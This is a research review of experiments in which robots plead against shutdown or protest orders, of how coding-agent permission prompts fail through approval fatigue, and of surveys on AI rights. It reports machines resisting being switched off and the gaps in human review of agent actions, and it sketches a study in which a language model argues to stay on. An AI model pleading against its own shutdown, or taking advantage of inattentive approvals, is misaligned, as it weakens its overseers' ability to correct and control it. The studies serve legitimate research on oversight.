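If people hesitated as long after the remark about the data as after the stated fear, they would be reacting to unexpected speech. The claim of fear would be responsible if many more people left the robot on after the fourth remark than after the third. Because the longer plea takes more time to say, timing would have to start when the robot stopped speaking, as it did in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues.

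### A robot cat that begged everyone

Eleven years earlier, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment in which a robot pleaded with every participant. The robot, iCat, was a 38-centimetre cat with a movable face. Each person played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the robot as a partner. The robot's suggestions were either good or poor, and it was either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

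Before the game, participants read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot began to beg, saying things like "You are not going to switch me off are you?" As the participant turned a dial towards "off", the robot's speech slowed until it stopped. Turning the dial back sped it up again.

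All 38 participants whose data the researchers analysed switched the robot off. Their average times were:

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the agreeable robot with good suggestions as the disagreeable one with poor suggestions. The robot begged in all four groups, so the differences between them must come from how it had behaved during the game, or from chance. Each of the two groups with good suggestions had only eight people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care in interpreting the results.

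They interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as somewhat alive. Gratitude would also explain it, since the robot that made good suggestions had helped its partner win. People may also have felt they should answer a polite and competent robot before switching it off. Bartneck recalled on the radio station KAZU (2013) that participants argued with the robot, telling it, for example, "I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

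These times are not comparable with those of Horstmann and colleagues. Bartneck's times ran from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", so they included the robot's begging and anything the participant said in reply. Horstmann's started after the plea and ended at the first press of the button. The gap between 34.5 and 14.4 seconds therefore does not mean that people were more reluctant to switch off the cat.

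The two experiments also gave opposite results on friendliness. People took longer to switch off the agreeable cat than the disagreeable one, but after a plea they took longer to switch off the unfriendly Nao than the friendly one. Bartneck's disagreeable robot should also have surprised people when it begged, yet they switched it off fairly quickly. Perhaps begging seemed less out of character for a pushy robot than for one that had shown no personality. The groups were small, so one of the two results may also be due to chance.

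### An instruction or a choice

Nobody in Bartneck's experiment refused, although the consequences for the robot sounded worse than in Horstmann's. The cat would lose its memory forever, whereas Nao would only be off. The main difference was that Bartneck's experimenter instructed participants to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's told them they could if they wanted to.

News reports have made the instruction sound more forceful than it was. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes an authority figure modelled on the one in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that an observing scientist forced participants to turn the machine off. But according to the original paper, the experimenter was in another room, gave the instruction once and did not press anyone to obey it, and participants were free to leave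 the robot on.

A plain instruction was apparently enough to get participants to switch the robot off. They had agreed to take part, accepted five euros and known from the start how the session would end. They may also have assumed that the researchers could restart the robot, despite what they had read about its memory on the instruction sheet.

Horstmann's participants had more freedom, but some took the experimenter's announcement as a request to switch the robot off. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the announcement 2.9 on average. Those who took it as a request faced conflicting requests from the experimenter and the robot. More of them might have left the robot on if the announcement had clearly offered a free choice.

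An experiment that did copy Milgram's procedure also suggests that people will obey a human authority even when they feel compassion for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a study in which participants gave a robot what they believed were electric shocks whenever it made a mistake. All of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, even though they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In the matching experiment with a human victim, 40% went that far.

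Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when switching a robot off would destroy its memory or personality. His experiment did not test this, because it gave every participant the same warning about the robot's memory. Neither switch-off experiment varied how firmly the experimenter asked. A stronger test would instruct some people to switch the robot off and let others choose, and would have the robot plead in only half the cases.

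### Defending a tower of cans

A robot can also object to an order that affects its work rather than itself. In 2014, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz reported an experiment in which a Nao robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower it had just built. About half the participants who heard the protest left the tower standing. When the robot obeyed without protest, every participant had it knock the tower down.

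In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz repeated the procedure to find out whether the robot's voice explained the earlier results. Participants thought they were testing how well the robot understood spoken commands. They saw three towers of aluminium cans and watched the robot finish the red one and express pride in it. They then had to order the robot to knock down at least one tower, and the experimenter said that knocking down more would make a better test.

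The robot made no objection about the yellow and blue towers. If a participant chose the red one, its protests grew stronger with each command:

| Command | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| First | "But I just built the red tower." |
| Second | "Please, I worked really hard on it." |
| Third | "Please, no," while kneeling with its head in its hands and sobbing |
| Fourth | It walked slowly to the tower and knocked it down |

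The robot spoke these lines to half of the 42 participants. The other half read them on a laptop screen, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. The red tower was still standing at the end of 8 of 21 sessions (38%) with the speaking robot and 11 of 21 (52%) with the written messages. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that people give way to a robot only because they hear a voice.

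Briggs and colleagues conclude from a further analysis that spoken protests probably make people slightly more hesitant than written ones. But in their own counts, more people spared the tower after written protests. The experiment was probably too small to show which format works better. The researchers also assigned participants to a format by the day they came, so differences between days could have affected the comparison.

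The two groups gave different reasons for sparing the tower. Four of the six people who answered the question after spoken protests mentioned the robot's display of emotion. After written protests, 10 of 11 mentioned its general reluctance and only one mentioned the crying posture. Sobbing may have added little to the number of people who spared the tower, even though those who heard it often gave it as their reason. The reasons people gave for leaving Nao switched on may likewise not fully explain why they did so.

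The protests also made the order harder to carry out. A participant had to repeat it three times before the robot obeyed, and could instead choose either of two other towers that drew no protest. Some may have given up because they wanted to finish, or because they thought the robot had misunderstood. A study could control for this by adding a group in which the robot asks for the same number of repetitions without giving a reason, for example by replying "Please repeat the command."

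In this experiment and the two on switching off, more people gave way when the experimenter left them more room to do so:

| Experiment | What the experimenter asked for | People who gave way to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch the robot off | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues (plea only) | Switch it off if you like | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Briggs and colleagues | Knock down at least one of three towers | 19 of 42 (45%) |

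The studies also differed in their robots, appeals and consequences, so the table cannot establish that the instructions caused the pattern. It does show that a single figure for how often people give in to a pleading robot would be misleading. A technician whose employer has told them to shut down a machine is in a situation closer to that of Bartneck's participants than Horstmann's.

### Robovie and the closet

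Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels, complained of unfairness, whereas the robots in the other experiments mostly appealed to fear or effort. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent 15 minutes with it before an adult shut it in a closet. The sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, which traces the idea to a closet scene in a science-fiction film the researchers had watched together.

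Robovie first showed the child an aquarium, said it was interested in the sea and played a guessing game. A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout. When it was Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

Robovie replied, "But that's not fair," and complained that it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that the game did not matter to it. Robovie said this hurt its feelings. On the way to the closet, it said it was scared because the closet was dark and it would be alone, but the experimenter shut it in anyway.

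The first experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. These are the shares of children who took Robovie's side:

| Judgement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was not all right to stop its turn | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| It was not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
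| It should be paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| It should be allowed to vote for US president | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Most children agreed that Robovie deserved its turn in the game, and about half objected to putting it in the closet. Far fewer thought it should be free, so some evidently believed that a robot deserves its turn but that it is acceptable to sell it.

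The 88% figure is probably the least reliable measure of sympathy. The interviewer read Robovie's complaint aloud and asked whether the child agreed, and people tend to agree with statements presented this way. Some children may also have been objecting to the interruption of their own game, in which they had been giving Robovie clues, or defending the rule that everyone gets a turn.

Almost all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all said it would be fine to put a broom there. The result for Robovie was about halfway between the two. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required a child to call the act wrong, say it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a moral reason. On this test, 31% objected to putting Robovie in the closet and 74% objected to putting a person there.

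Robovie's own words may have influenced the children's reasons. The children cited welfare about equally often for the robot (50%) and the person (55%), but they cited fairness more often for the robot (35%) than for the person (10%). They had just heard Robovie complain of unfairness, whereas the person was imaginary and made no complaint. They may have repeated Robovie's argument, or they may have thought that being shut away harms a robot mainly by leaving it out.

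### Sympathy without intervention

Hardly any of the children spoke up for Robovie while the experimenter was putting it in the closet. Counting exclamations such as "Woah!", 1% gave a brief spoken response and 3% a longer one. More than half (58%) looked at the first experimenter, perhaps to see whether an adult would step in.

The children who stayed silent may still have been sincere in the interview. Robovie addressed its plea to the experimenter, not to them, and a nine-year-old may not feel able to contradict an adult in a laboratory. When Robovie asked the children directly, all of them moved a ball out of its way and 94% hugged it. These favours were easy to do, and no adult opposed them.

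Every child heard Robovie say that being put in the closet was unfair and that it was afraid, in the same order and after the same 15 minutes of friendly interaction. The study therefore cannot show how many children would have objected if Robovie had not complained, or whether the claim of unfairness persuaded more of them than the claim of fear.

Most of the children believed they had met an independent machine. When the interviewer told them that another child had thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% said that child was wrong. Overall, 60% thought Robovie had feelings, but only 43% of the 15-year-olds did. The older children were more sceptical on nearly every question, as older children also were in the study by Ayalon and colleagues about a robot that got no sticker. The researchers interviewed no adults, and the evidence on adults' views about rights for AI comes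 mostly from surveys.

### Who owns the robot

The children's answers about buying and selling depended heavily on who was doing it. Kahn and colleagues asked them to imagine that aliens had arrived on an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. In this scenario, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, compared with the 11% who had said a person could not sell it. Most also objected to the aliens making it their servant (72%), leaving it in a warehouse for years (72%) or crushing it for recycling (79%).

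The researchers used the aliens to remove human interests from the question. On that interpretation, many children thought Robovie mattered in its own right but its human owner's claims came first. A simpler explanation is that selling the robot looked like theft because the aliens had not made or bought it. The wording also changed, from whether a person *can* sell Robovie to whether it is *all right* for aliens to sell it. A child who knows that shops sell robots might answer yes to the first question without approving of the sale.

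If ownership explains the difference, people may give less weight to a robot's objection when the robot plainly belongs to someone. Horstmann's participants knew that the university's researchers were responsible for Nao, and the experimenter had given them permission to switch it off. A robot's owner doesn't need anyone else's permission, and may also have a reason to keep it running or to replace it.

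### Shutdown without a script

*It was Tragic* (2025) examines how people react to switching off a robot that does not use words. Participants sorted screws beside a robotic arm that watched them and moved as if interested. After about two minutes, the researcher asked them to press its power switch to "prevent overheating". The arm then either shut down normally or performed a specially designed movement. Participants rated the robot and described the experience in an interview.

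This experiment differs from the earlier ones in the stated purpose of the shutdown. In those, people had no reason to think that switching the robot off would help it. Here the switch protected the arm from damage, so someone who cared about the arm had a reason to press it. People might also be much less moved by a robot's plea if they had been told that it needed to cool down or would start again in the morning, though nobody seems to have tested this.

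There also seems to be no direct replication of the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, although *It was Tragic* cites a related 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues on compliance with a robot's request not to be turned off. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let a language model plead for itself while a participant decided whether to switch it off. The AI Harm Game comes closest, but its participants chose whether to hurt the system, not whether to shut it down.

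In such an experiment, unlike the earlier ones, the machine could respond to what participants said. Bartneck's participants told the cat that they had no choice, but it could reply only with lines from a protocol. A language model could ask why, offer to stay quiet, or point out that nobody would mind if it ran for another hour. To test whether its arguments or just the extra conversation led people to leave it on, researchers could have the model talk to a second group for just as long about something else. They could also pay participants to switch it off, and raise the payment until those who had left it running when no money was offered changed their minds.

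## Coding agents that ask permission to act

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and test software. As it works, it asks its user for permission to run a command, change a file or connect to a website. People probably answer these prompts more often than any other AI request for autonomy, since a developer can face dozens or hundreds a day.

### Why 97% approval is hard to interpret

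Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase.

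Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

Users also refuse requests for reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

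Developers' own accounts of their habits are better evidence that they pay little attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

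Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who reads every line of the finished program can still miss a command that deleted a folder or sent a password elsewhere, because these actions may leave no trace in the code.

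Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more requests.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

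To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to work with a coding agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

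The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. But people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the late figure may include more testers who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Random timing would remove this problem only if every session ran long enough to reach the late prompts.

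Working developers might do better than the testers. They know which folders matter and would lose their own work if something went wrong. The hired testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them cause real damage in a test environment. Refusing a command might also have seemed like obstructing the study. In Bartneck's experiment, every participant switched off a begging robot after one instruction from the experimenter.

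The testers also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People often take more care when they know they are being watched, so working developers might catch even fewer dangerous commands. But testers who thought the study was about coding may have focused on finishing the task and treated the prompts as an obstacle. The experiment can't show which influence was stronger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for developers at work. It does show that having a person approve each command can provide very little protection.

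Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced that the product would ask for permission less often by default. It also says that business customers who use the new setting complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), so it has a commercial reason to see prompts as a burden. Its conclusion could still be right, but no independent group appears to have repeated the study. In March, Anthropic wrote that handing the decision to software is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

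The company also examined real sessions, but only those its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. A language model graded the harm. The company did not assign users to either setting, so differences between the two groups' work could explain the gap.

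### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan for the whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the same people answer both.

How the request presents the action may explain part of this. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that users get the most information from plans and previews of file changes, and the least from the most common prompts, which show a raw command on a single line.

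The comparison is not a controlled test, though, because plans and commands differ in more than presentation. A plan determines the whole direction of the work, takes longer to read and appears far less often. Users may also reject a plan just to change one step. By the time the agent asks to run a command, they may already have approved the plan behind it, so they have less left to object to.

The difference in frequency alone could produce a gap of this size. If each plan led to 16 commands and users rejected each command independently with a probability of 3%, they would approve all 16 in about 61% of tasks (0.97 to the power of 16). They would reject at least one command in the other 39%, which matches the rejection rate for plans. The number 16 is invented, and real rejections probably cluster in tasks that go badly, but a 3% rejection rate per command does not mean users object to only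 3% of tasks.

A fair test would present the same action either as a raw command or as a one-step plan in plain language, with the format assigned at random and the same number of requests in each group.

### Changing what the prompt tells the user

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They showed 80 volunteers requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor report.csv, but the request didn't show that the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

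Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
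| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half from the first type to the last, while approvals of safe requests fell by about six percentage points. More information seems to have helped people distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just making them refuse more often.

The last two types contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of presentation. The consequence version told volunteers, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, this version reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per group, the experiment can't establish that presentation matters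 when the facts stay the same.

People without a software background can be fairly selective about what they approve when a request describes its consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action accepted 40% of these seven. Of this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

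The participants stopped 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Plain language may have helped, but the participants also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, compared with just one per session in Anthropic's study.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the reason an agent gives for its request, or to add a risk label to only some prompts. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did compare styles of warning about deceptive agents. People noticed interrupting alerts far more often than a static disclaimer, though some took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

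The missing experiment on agents' explanations would matter because users want reasons. When an agent asks to delete something, one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asks it why. If agents' explanations are as persuasive as stated needs were in the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, they could lead users to approve unsafe actions as well as safe ones. The experiment would therefore have to measure approvals of both, as Hossain and colleagues did.

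### When it is reasonable to approve without checking

Checking a request is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the check:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* is the chance that a check catches a dangerous one, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the burden of the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check catches 80% of dangerous requests. If each check takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at 60 dollars an hour, it costs 50 cents, so it is worth doing only if a dangerous request would cause more than 625 dollars of harm (0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8)). Routine approval is sensible if the worst likely outcome is the loss of an afternoon's work worth 200 dollars, because each check would prevent an average of only 16 cents of harm. It would be reckless if the agent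 could wipe a customer database worth 50,000 dollars, because each check would then prevent an average of 40 dollars of harm.

Users can also save their attention for the requests most likely to cause harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A user can approve nearly all requests and still be careful in this way, provided they recognise the dangerous ones.

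A tired user's glance at a permission prompt may be worse value than either a careful check or no check. Suppose the glance takes 8 seconds, about the average per prompt in Yan's experiment, and catches 5% of dangerous requests, as testers did late in a session. It costs about 13 cents and is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed roughly $2,700. This supports the case for fewer prompts, regardless of who argues for them, as long as the remaining prompts cover the most harmful actions and users read them.

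The calculation changes when someone else bears the harm. A developer who would suffer only a tenth of the loss benefits personally from checking carefully only when the total harm exceeds 6,250 dollars, even though the check is worthwhile for everyone together above 625 dollars.

The calculation also explains why approval rates measured in laboratories may not apply at work. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of all requests were unsafe. At that rate, the same check is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $1.25, so participants had good reason to read everything. The researchers expect habit to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare.

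The timing of a request also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared asking people to confirm an agent's work at points during a task with asking only at the end. Checking during the task shortened it by 13.5%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. Checks can save time even when nothing dangerous is at stake, because a mistake found early leaves less work to redo.

### Permission granted in advance

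Many users turn off at least some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. Of these rules, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% permit almost anything in practice, for example by allowing any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

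The 97% figure counts only the prompts that users see, which leaves out these permissions. Users who avoid prompts this way grant every request in advance, so the true share of actions that go ahead without objection must be higher than 97%.

Users who set an "Always Allow" rule do not necessarily trust the agent. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. Some users may also run the agent in an isolated environment, where even broad permissions let it do little damage.

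*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users approved actions had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make the action's effects clear. The reports can't show how risky either practice is, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

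People grant coding agents more permission as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports data Anthropic published in February, which show that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Over the same period, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

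Growing trust may not be the only reason users turn on automatic approval. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), available in The Greek Courier, that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may just have changed a setting they never wanted. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may differ from people who tried the agent and gave up.

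Commercial agents often make users choose between approving many separate requests and handing the decisions to software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. One proposed alternative is to let people set rules in advance about consequences they understand, such as spending money or deleting something.

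Yan tested this with another 35 participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules.

Some of that difference arises because "never" rules automatically blocked certain actions, so only people who were less opposed to those actions were asked to approve them. But even when the blocked actions are counted as refusals, 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead. Setting rules may have made people feel protected and therefore less watchful, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group alone, so the groups may have differed from the start.

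## What people say they would grant: surveys on AI rights and autonomy

Developers approve almost every action a coding agent proposes, yet in surveys freedom is among the things people least want AI systems to have. The developers are approving one action by a tool they chose, while survey respondents may be considering whether a machine should choose its own work. Only a legislature could grant a machine that kind of right, so researchers have to measure opinions instead of behaviour.

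### Eleven possible rights

For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about 11 rights that future AI systems or robots might have. Participants then spent about a minute and a half reading one of four explanations of how legal rights work, and answered again. The table shows average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

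| Right | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
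| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right that more people supported than opposed, and the margin was small. The two least popular were the right to hold assets and the right to life, which correspond to an AI asking for money and asking not to be switched off. A smaller sample of 164 people, chosen to represent the US population, ranked the rights in much the same order.

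The wording affected participants' answers. They were more willing to accept that "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" than that robots should have a right to enter contracts. They also supported protection from cruelty less when the statement called it a right. Lima and colleagues suggest that indirect wording sounds like a new duty for people, which is easier to accept than a new right for a machine. The right to life was an exception. Its indirect version, "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots", was the least popular of the three, perhaps because it spells out what people would lose.

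The most effective explanation gave examples of non-humans that have rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River. It raised support by an average of 0.41 points, compared with 0.13 for an explanation of how women, enslaved people and children had been denied rights. Because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, the difference is good evidence that the content of an explanation affected support.

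The overall rise in support is less certain because there was no control group that read no explanation. Lima and colleagues doubt that participants were simply responding to the researchers' expectations, since support rose so consistently. But all four explanations were at least mildly sympathetic to AI rights, so people who wanted to please the researchers would have become more supportive whichever one they read.

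### Rights for sentient AI, or a ban on it

People may oppose rights for AI because they doubt it can feel anything, so some surveys ask about sentient AI, meaning systems that can have good or bad experiences. The best-known series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation. In its 2023 wave, 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

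More people would prefer that nobody built such a system. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI in November and December 2024. The paper gives 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023, but Anthis and colleagues give 69% for 2023, so it is unclear whether support rose after 2023. The institute repeated the survey in 2025, but Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) doesn't include the results.

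A person can consistently support both a ban on sentient AI and rights for it. Someone who thinks a sentient AI would deserve protection has a reason to oppose creating one that its owners might mistreat.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found much less support for a ban. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

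| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

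The AIMS percentage leaves out people who chose "No opinion", which explains some of the difference. If the survey by Dreksler and colleagues left out everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed, public support for a government ban would rise from 31% to 43%, still far below the 66% in AIMS. The wording may explain the rest, since "sentient AI" may remind people of films in which machines rebel.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked people what an AI should be granted if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Large majorities of both groups wanted it to have responsibilities, such as being honest and answering for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it should receive respect and legal protection. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy and maintenance, which 49% of the public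 and 35% of the researchers supported. An AI that convinced people it could feel might gain some protection from harm, but it would still have trouble persuading them to grant it autonomy.

On average, members of the public and researchers both said they would need to be about 60% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. But the median member of the public put the chance that any AI system already had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. People may apply a lower standard when they act, since many participants in the AI Harm Game spared a chatbot even though they doubted it could suffer.

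People who confide in chatbots are divided too. In September 2025 the polling company Verasight surveyed 353 Americans who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. According to its summary, *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and 34% thought no AI should have any. The rest were unsure. The summary gives no figures for people who had not used AI this way, so we can't tell from it whether confiding in a chatbot makes people more sympathetic to AI rights.

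### An assistant that feels and an assistant that decides

Stories about AI often describe machines that both have feelings and make their own decisions, which makes it hard to tell which trait people are responding to. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated the two traits in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion.

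The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze entered the room, Corion stopped calculating and decided to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. In the contrasting versions, Corion could not turn itself on, or felt nothing. Every participant also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

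The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) combined the descriptions, so that Corion had one capacity, both or neither. The effects in the fourth experiment, calculated here from the reported test statistics, were as follows in standard deviations:

| Reaction | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
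| Seeing a mind in Corion | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Agreeing that AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Agreeing that fairness applies to AIs | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Seeing AI as harmful to people | 0.11 | Not significant |
| Supporting bans on advanced AI | Not significant | Not significant |

Across all four experiments and seven measures, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues explain the difference by how central feeling is to the way people think about minds. The sentience description also led people to infer autonomy, raising Corion's perceived autonomy by about 37 points out of 100 in the second experiment. In the first, the autonomy description raised perceived sentience by about 30 points. Participants in a pilot study had included free will among the capacities that make something sentient.

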